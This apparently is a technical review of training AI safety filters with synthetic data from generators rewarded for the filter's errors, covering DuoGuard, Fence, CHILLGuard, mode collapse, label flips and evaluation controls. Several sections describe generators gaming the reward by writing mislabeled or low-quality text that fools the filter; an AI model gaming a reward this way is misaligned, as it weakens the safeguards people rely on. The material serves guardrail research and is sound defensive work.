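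The classifier had to be good enough before it could guide the generator. When it had been trained for fewer than three passes over the data, the generator could exploit its weaknesses with trivial examples, and the classifier then overfitted to those examples.

The paper's definition of the reward is also inconsistent. The text describes the reward as the classifier's cross-entropy loss, but the equation, in slightly different notation, is

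$$r = -\sum_{t} \sum_{w \in V} q_t(w) \log p_t(w)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $p_t(w)$ is the predicted probability of token $w$ at position $t$, and $q_t(w)$ is 1 for the token that appears there and 0 for all others. This is a language model's loss on the wording of a text. It adds up how improbable each token is and doesn't use the safety label. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each would earn a reward of 46, and forty would earn 92, so the generator could gain by writing longer or stranger text. The wrong labels fit the description in the text better, because a harmful request labelled "safe" raises the classifier's loss even if its wording is ordinary. The equation may therefore be a mistake, but the paper leaves some doubt about which reward produced the results.

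A simple filter did better than either use of the loss. Ilin and colleagues converted each synthetic example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept the examples whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to those of real validation examples. Training on the filtered data gave an F1 of 0.77 and an AUPR of 0.79 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.55 and 0.56 for the full set of a million synthetic examples. Both scores are higher than any in the table above. Unlike the loss reward, the filter had the advantage of using real examples from the target benchmark.

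### Fence

*Fence*, from JPMorgan Chase, also describes its system as inspired by GANs, but it rewards realistic queries rather than queries the guardrail gets wrong. A language model called the discriminator sees one real query and one synthetic query, decides which is synthetic, and explains why. Another model uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt. The guardrail is trained only after this process ends.

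The developers tested two guardrails on queries from the bank's own applications. One detects prompt injection, an attempt to override an application's instructions, and the other detects questions outside the application's subject. They compared data from the full process with data from a single pass through the generator. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes:

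| Guardrail | Training data | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic questions | Single pass | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Off-topic questions | Full process | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Prompt injection | Single pass | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Prompt injection | Full process | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The off-topic test contains 154 safe queries and 46 unsafe ones. A guardrail that allowed everything would have an accuracy of 0.77 and a macro F1 of 0.44. Single-pass data therefore produced a guardrail hardly better than none. The full process produced a useful one, although its accuracy was still slightly below 0.77.

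Realism mattered, perhaps because all the safe training queries were real and all the unsafe ones were synthetic. A classifier could therefore get every training label right by recognising synthetic text. That classifier would allow every query in the test set, because they are all real. More realistic unsafe queries prevent this by making synthetic text harder to recognise.

Every synthetic query was harmful and every real one was safe, which also caused trouble when the developers tried to improve the discriminator's prompt. The first revision already contained an instruction to look for harmful content, and the discriminator stopped judging whether the language looked real. The developers then froze the discriminator's prompt and changed only the generator's.

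These results come from small tests. The difference in accuracy amounts to about 17 of the 581 queries in the prompt-injection set and about 6 of 200 in the off-topic test. The larger difference in macro F1 is better evidence, but it depends heavily on the 46 unsafe queries. All the data came from one company.

### Newer systems

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DuoGuard's loop to Chinese. It starts with 405,007 training examples, including new ones written with indirect expressions, cultural allusions and words that sound alike. Four language models vote on the safety labels of the newly collected and generated examples, and a fifth breaks ties. The first synthetic batch again comes from an untrained generator, which rewrites each seed four times, and training on the classifier's errors begins afterwards.

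CHILLGuard's preference rules are looser than DuoGuard's, which never prefer a text that fails DuoGuard's harmfulness check. CHILLGuard's generator scores the quality of its own texts from 1 to 5, but a low-quality text that the classifier misclassifies can still be preferred over a high-quality text that it classifies correctly. CHILLGuard can therefore reward a text that is misclassified only because of its low quality.

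CHILLGuard also varies $\beta$ during training. DPO implies a reward gap for each pair, which grows as the generator learns to favour the preferred text. CHILLGuard sets

$$\beta_M = \beta \, \frac{\sigma(\text{average gap in the batch})}{\sigma(\text{running average gap})}$$

If the running average is 1 and the batch's average is 0, $\beta$ falls by about a third, which lets the generator move further from its reference. A "hard" pair is one on which the generator has not yet learned the preference, and it may not be especially difficult for the classifier.

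The largest CHILLGuard model reached an F1 of 89.8% on the project's own test set, about 12 points above the next best guardrail. Yu and colleagues built the training and test sets with the same pipeline and definitions of harm, which gives their model an advantage over guardrails trained on other definitions. The comparison covers complete systems, so it doesn't measure how much the feedback helped.

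*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial guardrail whose synthetic training data is based on confirmed failures instead of the loss. When the guardrail has a new gap, such as an attack technique it misses, a language model receives a description of the gap and at least 30 confirmed examples, then writes equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. If the gap is a new technique, the model also applies it to harmless requests so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block requests for their form alone. The confirmed examples give the model a more reliable starting point than a high loss does.

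In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train an attacking and a defending language model together. The defender has to remain useful as a language model and is not a separate filter. The game is non-zero-sum, meaning one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, and it bases rewards on preferences between outputs. In DuoGuard's theoretical game, apart from the KL penalty, the generator gains whatever the classifier loses, even if the loss comes from a wrong label. A non-zero-sum game could reward the attacker for something more specific.

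### Selecting with the loss or rewarding it

The most promising methods use the classifier's errors to select examples whose labels have some other support. Apple's first method took hard examples from existing datasets and removed those with the highest loss. DuoGuard's first round kept misclassified requests only if they passed a harmfulness check. Neither result comes from a fully controlled experiment, but both methods are less likely to let label flips into the data than a reward based on loss alone.

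DuoGuard later trains its generator on the classifier's errors too, but Deng and colleagues report no failure like Apple's. Their system ties every request to a labelled seed, checks whether the request is harmful, ignores the size of the loss, and retrains the classifier on the original data together with the new examples. Apple's reward had no label check, and Apple further trained the classifier on the generated examples. Any of these differences could explain the better outcome, but neither study tested them separately.

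The two clearest improvements in these studies came from making synthetic data more like real requests, without using the guardrail's loss. Apple's similarity filter and Fence's full process both beat versions without that step. When a system guided by loss also filters its data or starts from real examples, realism is therefore a serious alternative explanation for any improvement.

For the chatbot company, the simpler first step is to generate borderline requests with an ordinary language model, check their labels and train the filter on the ones it misclassifies. Constitutional Classifiers achieved strong results without sending the loss back to the generator. Training the generator on the filter's errors would be worthwhile only if it produced a better filter than this process does with the same number of examples and the same mix of topics and languages.

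## Why does a generator rewarded for classifier errors collapse or cheat?

A generator rewarded for a classifier's errors can fail even when its training works as planned. The reward is highest on a small part of what the generator can write, so maximising it narrows the output. Many of the highest-scoring texts may also simply have the wrong label. Retraining the classifier then changes the reward, and the two models can keep changing in response to each other without converging.

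### How the reward narrows the output

Reinforcement-learning methods of this kind usually maximise the average reward $r$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$J(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g_{\text{ref}})$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which generator does best. Define a distribution

$$g^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, g_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

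where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(g) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the second is zero only when $g = g^*$. The best generator is therefore the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of text, and the rarest earns the highest reward:

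| Kind of text | Reward | Reference share | Share at β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.1 | 90% | 81.0% | 55.7% | 3.5% | under 0.01% |
| Less common | 1 | 9% | 12.7% | 13.7% | 2.1% | under 0.01% |
| Rare | 4 | 1% | 6.3% | 30.6% | 94.4% | over 99.9% |

The reward multiplies the rare kind's probability, relative to the common kind's, by 49 at $\beta = 1$. Halving $\beta$ squares this multiplier, so it is about 2,400 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 6 million at $\beta = 0.25$. The penalty never reduces any kind's probability to zero, but at $\beta = 0.25$ a batch of 10,000 texts would contain, on average, fewer than one text from the first two kinds combined.

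The rare kind may include many texts. If they all receive the same reward, they keep the proportions they had in the reference. If one text receives a slightly higher reward than the others, the generator's output concentrates on it as $\beta$ approaches zero, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows for image generators.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of variety as the natural result of optimising the objective correctly. Giving two phrasings the same reward doesn't prevent it. If the reference model writes one 50 times as often as the other, the ratio stays at 50 to 1 for every value of $\beta$.

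Dymetman argues that the problem gets worse because a real network usually can't match the ideal distribution exactly. In one of Dymetman's examples, a valid output earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, much as a generator might earn 1 for fooling a classifier. Three of the five possible outputs are valid. One imperfect generator is valid 93% of the time and keeps the reference proportions among the valid outputs. Another is valid 98% of the time but produces the same output 88% of the time. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, the repetitive generator scores higher, because its extra 5 percentage points of validity outweigh its larger penalty.

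### Keeping variety, and what it costs

The simplest fix is a stronger penalty. At $\beta = 2$ the rare kind makes up only 6% of the output, but 81% is still common text, so despite the guidance, the developer mostly gets what the reference model would have written anyway.

The penalty also has to compare the generator with the original reference. If it uses the previous round's generator instead, as Apple's did, and the rewards don't change between rounds, the multipliers accumulate, so two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same result as one at 0.5, and four rounds the same as one at 0.25.

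*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL penalty only counteracts a pressure toward collapse that the objective itself creates. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome. With this change and no KL penalty, the generator produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, which in the example would be 2%, 20% and 78%. The method is harder to apply to free text because a long text rarely occurs twice, so a developer would have to sort texts into kinds and estimate how common each kind is.

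GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the best generator has many peaks. One possible way to do this is to add $-\beta \ln g_{\text{ref}}(x)$ to the reward. In the formula for $g^*$, this term cancels the reference probability, so all texts with equal original rewards become equally likely. But the reference probability also favours natural wording, so a developer should make this change only for texts that have already passed a quality check.

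A diversity reward lowers the score of texts that resemble others in the batch. It depends on how similarity is measured, and a measure based on shared words will count a paraphrase as new. Judging a whole batch at once, as PacGAN does, gives a single score that doesn't show which texts to change. Training several generators multiplies the compute needed and may not add much variety, since every generator gets the most reward for exploiting the same weakness in the classifier unless the reward also favors differences between them.

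### Hard requests and wrong labels

Suppose the chatbot company's generator has to write safe requests. One of its requests really is safe, but the filter gives it only a 0.4 probability of being safe, so it earns a reward of −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Another is plainly unsafe, and the filter correctly gives it a 0.02 probability of being safe, so it earns −ln 0.02 = 3.91. At $\beta = 1$, the reward multiplies the probability of generating the first request by 2.5 and the second by 50.

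An easy request, with a probability of 0.9, would earn about 0.1. The three rewards roughly match those in the table, so its rows could represent easy requests, hard requests and label flips. At $\beta = 1$, flips outnumber hard requests by more than two to one. No value of $\beta$ raises the share of hard requests above about 14%, because flips come to dominate as the penalty weakens. In this example the generator collapses onto wrong labels, much as Apple's generator did when it wrote unsafe text after being asked for safe text.

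Image generators had the same problem earlier. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues fine-tuned a GAN to produce handwritten digits that a fixed classifier would misread (*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, 2019). Human judges saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled the classifier. The other 20% would have been mislabeled examples in a training set.

Fine-tuning with the reward made misclassified images far more common, so the output as a whole probably contained more wrong labels. However, the proportion of wrong labels among misclassified images did not increase. Before fine-tuning, only 66% of these images showed the intended digit, probably because an unguided GAN fools a good classifier mainly by drawing something other than that digit.

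### What wrong labels do to the filter

Suppose a single number $x$ measures how harmful a request looks. The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, normally distributed around 1, and 1,000 harmless ones around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. An ideal filter blocks everything above 0. The probability it assigns to a request being harmless would be 0.4 at $x = 0.2$, matching the hard request, and 0.02 at about $x = 1.95$, matching the unsafe request.

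Now the generator adds requests that follow the harmful distribution but carry the label "safe":

| Flips added | Filter blocks above | Harmful requests blocked | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 74% | 0.67 |
| 900 | 1.15 | 44% | 0.53 |

With 1,000 flips, the filter would block nothing at the usual threshold of 0.5. The last column matters for developers who set the threshold themselves, because after 500 flips, a filter that blocks only scores above 0.7 lets every request through.

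If the generator also adds 500 harmless requests labelled "harmful", the boundary moves back to 0. The probabilities then stay between 0.33 and 0.67, so the filter keeps the same ranking but is never confident.

The reward favours plainly harmful flips, which can make a filter allow a more harmful request while blocking a milder one. If the 500 flips cluster around $x = 2$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, a flexible filter would give a request at 2 only a 0.37 probability of harm and allow it, but would give a milder request at 0.5 a probability of 0.72 and block it. A filter limited to a single boundary couldn't learn this gap and would shift the boundary instead.

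### Limiting the reward

A developer can cap the reward so that confident errors earn nothing extra. With a cap of 1 in the three-kinds example, hard requests and flips get the same reward, so the output keeps the reference model's 9-to-1 ratio between them. At $\beta = 0.25$, the output would be 72% hard requests, 8% flips and 20% easy requests. DuoGuard gets some of this protection by ignoring the size of the loss. The cap doesn't remove any flips, so it works badly if the reference model already writes many of them.

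Dunn and colleagues similarly used a reward that tapered off once the classifier had misclassified an image, and they trained the generator for realism alone on randomly chosen steps. Without those steps, nearly all the images fooled the classifier but looked noticeably unrealistic. When they trained a GAN from scratch on both goals, the gradients for realism and for fooling the classifier came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a GAN that already generated realistic digits reduced this conflict.

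Discarding the examples with the highest loss also removes many flips, but it removes the filter's worst mistakes too. If the filter gives the nurse's question about overdoses a 0.02 probability of being safe, the question has the same loss as the plainly unsafe request. The method is also safer on a fixed dataset, where Apple used it, than inside a reward. If the developer discards everything with a probability below 0.05, a flip at 0.06 still receives a reward of 2.81, three times as much as the hard request. The generator would then learn to write flips with probabilities just above 0.05.

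### Checking the label

The developer can reward the generator only for texts whose labels pass an independent check. In the example, a perfect check would reduce the reward for every flip to zero. At $\beta = 0.25$, hard requests would then make up 78% of the output and flips 0.2%. The developer can use a weak penalty, because the texts with the highest reward are now the useful ones.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a reward of this kind for mathematics. A generator inserts errors into correct solutions, and a second model, the detector, learns to find them. The generator receives 1 point for a wrong step that the detector accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the detector catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. A separate program determines whether the step is wrong by comparing its numbers, entities and order of operations with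 a reference solution.

The generator's errors became harder to detect, as intended. For example, on a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces, and later took a simple average where the problem needed a weighted one. Juneja and colleagues then used the detector to guide four language models on five sets of maths problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing detector, although a simple average of their published scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

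Safety labels are harder to check because a borderline request has no reference solution. Optimsyn's gate is an easier check because it tests only basic validity before assigning an influence score.

A request has to pass the check to earn any reward. If passing only added a bonus of 1, the hard request would earn 1.92 in total, while the flip would fail the check and still earn 3.91.

A language model can act as the judge, but its mistakes may be systematic. Suppose the judge catches nine out of ten flips and always misses the same tenth. Those missed flips were 0.1% of the reference model's output, but at $\beta = 0.5$ they grow to 63% of the generator's output. If the judge's mistakes were random, so that every flip had a 10% chance of passing each time, the average reward for a flip would be 0.4 and flips would make up about 1% of the output.

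A judge's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be as part of a reward. Systematic mistakes are most dangerous when the judge and the generator share them, as they may in DuoGuard, where both started as the same model. If that model classifies a harmful kind of request as harmless, the generator will write such requests under the label "safe" and the judge will accept the label. Running the same judge twice doesn't help, but a judge from another family of models, or one with a different written policy, is more likely to catch the mistake.

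If people audit 300 randomly chosen texts and find no label flips, the true rate is probably below 1%. But this result covers only the generator that wrote those texts. After its next update, the generator may produce flips in a new way, so each round needs its own audit. Auditors should also check the texts with the highest reward separately, because flips are most likely there, though they will disagree about some of those texts.

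### Going round in circles

Even with correct labels, the two models may never settle. Let $a$ be the filter's leniency towards requests framed as fiction, and let $b$ be positive when the generator writes mostly harmful fiction and negative when it writes mostly harmless fiction. The filter's loss is roughly $ab$, which is high when it is lenient with harmful requests or strict with harmless ones. At each step, the filter moves to lower the loss and the generator moves to raise it:

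$$a \leftarrow a - \eta b, \qquad b \leftarrow b + \eta a$$

If the filter starts lenient ($a = 1$), the generator starts balanced ($b = 0$) and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, the generator begins to write harmful fiction and the filter becomes stricter. After about 16 steps the filter is neutral and should stop there, but the generator is now writing mostly harmful fiction, so the filter keeps getting stricter. After about 32 steps the filter is very strict, and the generator switches to harmless fiction. Each step moves the two models 0.5% further from the balanced point, so after a full circle of 63 steps they are 37% further from it than when they started.

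One remedy is an optimistic update, which doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one. This partly accounts for the other model's next update. In this game it reduces the distance by 0.5% per step, so the models spiral inwards. A small penalty that pulls both variables towards zero also works.

Juneja and colleagues used both remedies. They prove that, with KL and entropy terms for both players, optimistic updates converge to a Nash equilibrium. Like DuoGuard's theorem, the proof concerns an idealised game, and they don't claim that their networks find the equilibrium. With one of the language models, overall accuracy was 85.2% with the full method, 80.9% without the entropy term, 79.2% without optimistic updates and 78.4% without either. The gains are substantial, but final accuracy doesn't show whether the models had been circling.

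Circling is harmful partly because classifiers forget. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes catastrophic forgetting as the loss of earlier abilities when training on new data overwrites them. A filter that continues training only on harmless fiction can lose its ability to detect the harmful fiction from an earlier round, so the generator can use that fiction again.

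Keeping the data from every round addresses this. The harmful and harmless phases roughly cancel out over a full cycle, so a filter that uses all the data is trained on a balanced mixture. Juneja and colleagues drew half of the detector's training data from correct solutions and half from errors by current and past versions of the generator. They don't report a run without the past versions, so the benefit of including them is unknown.

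Retraining from scratch on all the data, as DuoGuard does, also keeps the latest batch from having too much influence. The compute grows with each round, and after ten equal rounds the classifier has processed 55 batches instead of ten. Wrong labels also stay in the training data, so a developer who discovers a kind of mislabeled example in round five has to remove it from the earlier rounds as well.

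Training a classifier to resist old attacks doesn't protect it against new ones. In each round, Dunn and colleagues added 80,000 adversarial digits to the classifier's training set, continued training until it classified almost all of them correctly, and then fine-tuned the original GAN against it again. After 30 rounds, the GAN could still learn to fool the classifier with most of its images. Dunn and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to resist earlier attacks while the generator kept finding new ones.

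### Does recovering accuracy rule out collapse?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that their discriminator's accuracy shows their generator did not collapse. Argument mining means finding the claims and premises in a text and identifying which ones support or attack others. The discriminator receives one real annotated text and three synthetic ones, and must pick out the real one. Its loss is the generator's main reward, so the system rewards realism. The argument-mining model is not involved until the data are finished.

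With only 15 real student essays for training, the generated data raised one argument-mining model's average F1 from 45.2% to 53.3%. Data from a generator with no adversarial training gave 44.0%.

The discriminator's accuracy fell after every update to the generator and recovered when the discriminator was retrained. The table gives its accuracy before and after each retraining, and guessing would give 25%:

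| Texts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 55.0% → 80.0% | 63.0% → 86.2% | 67.0% → 88.4% |
| Public comments | 48.4% → 81.2% | 58.1% → 83.7% | 66.3% → 85.6% |
| Student essays | 50.0% → 71.5% | 60.2% → 90.0% | 64.3% → 79.5% |

A collapsed generator can still make the discriminator's accuracy fall repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues reason that it would not, because a collapsed generator would repeat itself and its texts would become easier to recognise. But suppose the generator writes every essay from a single template and changes the template each round. The discriminator's accuracy falls because it hasn't been trained on the new template, then recovers after retraining. The two models are circling again, and the generator's output is narrow in every round.

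The discriminator also can't detect when the generator writes nearly the same essay for a hundred different sources. It compares four texts at a time, and the three synthetic ones all come from the same source text, so it could detect repetition only within that set. The similarity penalty in the reward can't detect this either, because it compares each synthetic text only with its source.

The discriminator's accuracy provides little evidence against collapse, but other measurements are more informative. The entropy of the generator's output fell gradually on all three datasets, with the largest drop on the public comments, from 0.26 to 0.22. Plots of the argument structures show the synthetic texts spread more widely than the real ones, which is direct evidence of variety, although the plots don't quantify it. Severe collapse within three rounds therefore looks unlikely.

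In the published method, all three synthetic texts in a set receive the same discriminator reward, and GRPO scores each text relative to its group's average. If the group is that set, the shared reward cancels and only the similarity penalty affects training, so a generator trained without the penalty would have nothing to learn from. But that version scored 74.2% on the full set of essays, compared with 70.5% for the generator with no adversarial training. This suggests that the actual program works differently from the published description.

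Zhang and colleagues also tried a label check. They trained an argument-mining model on the real data, froze it, and added a reward for annotations that agreed with its predictions. Average F1 rose by 0.8 points on essays and 1.2 on medical abstracts but fell by 0.5 on public comments. The model had seen at most 27 real texts, so its labels can't have been very reliable.

### When repeated rounds cause model collapse

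Model collapse requires a generative model to learn from generated text, so it can happen to a generator that trains on its own successful texts but not to a frozen generator that follows new prompts each round.

The basic mechanism of collapse is the loss of rare cases. If 1% of requests concern a certain medicine, a sample of 100 generated requests has a 37% chance of containing none. A model trained on that sample may never write one again, and its successors can't recover the topic. With a sample of 1,000, the chance is 0.004%, and adding real requests in each round would bring the topic back. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists three factors that fit this example: the quality of the first model, the share of real data that developers retain, and how the sample size changes.

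Many systems learn from several models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such systems as a network, with an arrow from each model or data source to every model that learns from it. The paper defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Collapse occurs when a model learns from others that have no path back to a stable source, such as real data.

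Including some real data may not be enough to prevent collapse. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a model trains only on its own output, and a second model learns from both that model and a stable source. The second model also collapses because it keeps learning errors from the first. Wu and colleagues assume that every model is trained to copy the same real population. A generator rewarded for hard examples is trained to depart from that population, so their result applies to it only loosely.

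Researchers also disagree about how little synthetic data is enough to cause harm, partly because they measure different things. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, and notes that the field uses the term "model collapse" inconsistently. For example, a model's error can stop falling as the dataset grows without rising from round to round.

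### What a verifier adds, and where it leads

Xie and Hu call collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. That is too strong if something outside the loop checks the data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a model that generates data, keeps the examples a verifier accepts, and retrains on them. The model is a linear regression with unknown parameters $\theta^*$. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts an example $(x, y)$ if

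$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\,\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

where a smaller $r$ makes the verifier stricter and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise.

One round of filtering reduces the random error in the model's estimate but pulls it towards the verifier's estimate, $\theta_c$. If the verifier is accurate enough and accepts enough examples, the new model is better than one trained on the original real data alone. Over many rounds, with ever larger samples, the model converges to $\theta_c$, regardless of the true value. A stricter verifier makes the model converge to the same value faster.

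Suppose the true value is 0, the model starts at −1, and the verifier's estimate is 0.3. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to −0.35, −0.025, 0.14 and 0.22. Its error falls from 1 to 0.025 in two rounds and then rises towards 0.3. The developer would get the best model by stopping after the second round, but could only know this by testing on real data that neither the model nor the verifier has used.

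Yi and colleagues found similar behaviour in an image generator that started with 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of its images. After 40 rounds the FID was 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Without filtering, the generator degraded badly. But the best verifier had also been trained on all 60,000 digits, so much of the improvement came indirectly from real data. Verifiers trained on fewer digits gave smaller gains, and with the weakest the images stopped improving early or got worse. The verifier also rejected hard-to-generate digits more often than others, which reduced variety.

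A repeat of the test used a small language model that summarised news. Filtering improved its summaries for several rounds before the gains levelled off. Without filtering, the model didn't collapse, and its score fluctuated around its starting point over 15 rounds.

In a safety pipeline, the verifier checks the labels. If it labels every question about overdoses as harmful, the filter will learn to do the same over repeated rounds, however carefully the developer controls variety or circling. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the same problem in organisations whose verifiers are each based on only their own part of the data. The examples each verifier selects reflect that part and lose the variety of the whole.

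Its remedy is to have several parties score the synthetic data, which substantially reduced collapse in its experiments. The chatbot company could similarly have nurses, novelists and safety staff label some of the disputed requests in each round. This would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ, since several verifiers with the same bias would skew the filter just as one would.

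## How can one tell whether guided data has helped?

Suppose the chatbot company trains its filter on loss-guided requests and F1 on real requests rises from 0.70 to 0.77. The gain may come from the guidance, but it may also come from the extra data, a better balance between safe and harmful requests, longer training or luck. To find out, the company has to train several filters, changing only one thing at a time.

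### Isolating the signal

The company trains the same classifier on three datasets:

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| Real | The company's labelled requests |
| Unguided | The same requests plus 5,000 synthetic ones, written without feedback from the filter |
| Guided | The same requests plus 5,000 synthetic ones, written with feedback from the filter |

Both synthetic batches come from the same starting generator, pass the same label checks, and have the same mix of classes, topics and languages. All three classifiers train for the same number of steps, and the company repeats examples in the real dataset where necessary to match the class balance of the other two datasets. It tunes each filter's threshold on one set of real requests and scores the filter on another.

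If the unguided filter beats the real-only one, the synthetic data helped, and neither class balance nor longer training can explain the gain. Comparing the guided filter with the real-only one measures the combined effect of extra data and guidance. Only comparing the guided and unguided filters isolates the effect of guidance, and Deng and colleagues report no such comparison for DuoGuard.

Guidance also concentrates the synthetic data on a few kinds of example, and that alone could help or hurt, regardless of which kinds it picks. *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026) tests this on images of camouflaged objects. The researchers group unlabelled real images, measure how unsure the model is about each group, and divide a budget of 1,000 synthetic images so that the least certain groups get the most. One control keeps the same uneven shares but assigns them to the groups at random. Others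 reverse the ranking or assign the shares by the model's true error. The paper concludes that targeted synthetic data didn't help on this task. The company could add a shuffled control too. If the shuffled data works as well as the guided data, the filter's errors contained no useful information about what to generate.

The company should repeat the whole comparison with several random seeds, generating new synthetic data each time. Suppose the guided filter's F1 exceeds the unguided filter's by 0.03, −0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00 over five seeds. The average gain is 0.01, but the 95% margin of error is about 0.02, so the guidance may have had no effect.

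### Photographs of injuries

*Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (August 2026) shows why the choice of control matters. The researchers were training a classifier for robots that look for casualties after a disaster. Four hours of work with manikins and injury make-up typically produced 8 to 16 usable photographs, while each generator they ran themselves could make 2,000 images per class in under 48 GPU-hours.

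The dataset had 362 photographs of 211 subjects and covered five tasks, such as recognising severe bleeding or head injuries. In each task, about 70% of the subjects went into the training set and the rest into the test set, so no subject appeared in both. Each method then expanded the training set to 2,000 images per class. Methods that involved chance were run with three seeds. The score was macro-recall, the average of the classifier's recall on each class.

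Without any expansion, the classifier always predicted the most common class, which gives a macro-recall of 50% with two classes and 33% with three. Because this is easy to beat, the main control was AugMix, which makes new training images by blending randomly distorted versions of a real photograph. None of the seven generative methods consistently beat AugMix across the five tasks. The result was similar with a second classifier architecture, and on a larger set of welding images AugMix scored 80.5%, against 77.8% for the best generative method.

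The researchers also varied the ratio of real to synthetic images for three generators. The table gives macro-recall averaged over the five tasks:

| Generator | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:5 | 1:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT image model | 56.6% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 51.2% |
| IP-Adapter (varies a real photograph) | 62.1% | 61.8% | 61.2% | 58.0% |
| Img2Img (partly redraws a real photograph) | 59.6% | 57.6% | 60.6% | 58.2% |

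Each generator did best at a different ratio, and none did best at 1:10. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) also finds that accuracy can rise or fall depending on the amount of synthetic data and the size of the real training set. A comparison at a single ratio could therefore favour either the guided or the unguided data by accident. It is safer to try several ratios for both and choose among them using data separate from the final test.

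The synthetic images probably helped so little because they were too easy for classifiers trained on real photographs. The researchers tested how easy they were with about 50 hand-picked images from each of five generators. Many showed a typical injury in good light, without the dirt and awkward camera angles of the real photographs. The researchers acknowledge that selecting by hand may have favoured easy images.

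None of these generators received feedback from the classifier, so the study describes a weakness that loss guidance is meant to fix but doesn't test whether guidance fixes it. A developer can run the same test on guided data. After people have checked the labels, the classifier's loss should be higher on the guided examples than on the unguided ones.

The test sets were also small, with roughly 109 photographs per task, and the published error margins don't account for which photographs were chosen for testing. With the second architecture, IP-Adapter beat AugMix by an average of 6.7 points, but the gain was 32.6 points on head injuries and averaged only 0.3 on the other four tasks.

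### Are the hardest examples labelled correctly?

A better score doesn't show that the guided data are sound, so four further checks are useful. In the first, people label the 200 guided examples with the highest loss, 200 random guided examples and the 200 unguided examples with the highest loss, without seeing the intended label or the source. A bad result would be that the intended label is wrong for 60 examples in the first group and six in each of the others. High loss would then often indicate a label flip, and if the number of flips grew from round to round, the generator would be learning to produce them.

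Annotators won't always agree on whether a label is right. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who judged a chatbot's replies on mental health agreed 71% to 77% of the time. The company should therefore have at least two annotators check each label, count it as wrong only if all of them reject it, and set disputed examples aside.

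The labels in the real test set also need checking. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, reports that a notable portion of the apparent false alarms came from debatable benchmark labels. A classifier that had learned a better boundary could score lower on such a test.

### Is the variety still there?

Measures of variety compare embeddings of real and generated examples. Coverage draws a ball around each real example $r_i$, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour at distance $d_k(r_i)$, and counts how many of the $N$ balls contain a generated example $g_j$:

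$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_j \|g_j - r_i\| \le d_k(r_i)\right]$$

The generator's recall, which is unrelated to a classifier's recall, is the share of real examples that fall inside balls drawn around the generated examples. A single generated example far from the rest gets a very large ball, which can inflate recall but not coverage. If real requests are spread evenly over ten distinct topics and the generator writes about three of them, coverage is about 30% however many requests it writes.

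Low coverage isn't always bad, because guided data are supposed to differ from typical data. When Askari-Hemmat and colleagues compared kinds of guidance in 2023, entropy guidance had the lowest coverage and the highest accuracy. Coverage of the real requests that the filter gets wrong is a more useful figure. It would be a bad result if this figure fell from round to round, or if a topic disappeared.

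A generator that copies real examples gets high coverage but adds nothing new. In the injury study, the researchers measured how far each image was from its nearest training photograph. Of one GAN's images of severe bleeding, 3.1% fell below the first percentile of these distances for real images, compared with 1% of real images by definition. About 1.3% of the GAN's images were closer to a training photograph than any two training photographs were to each other.

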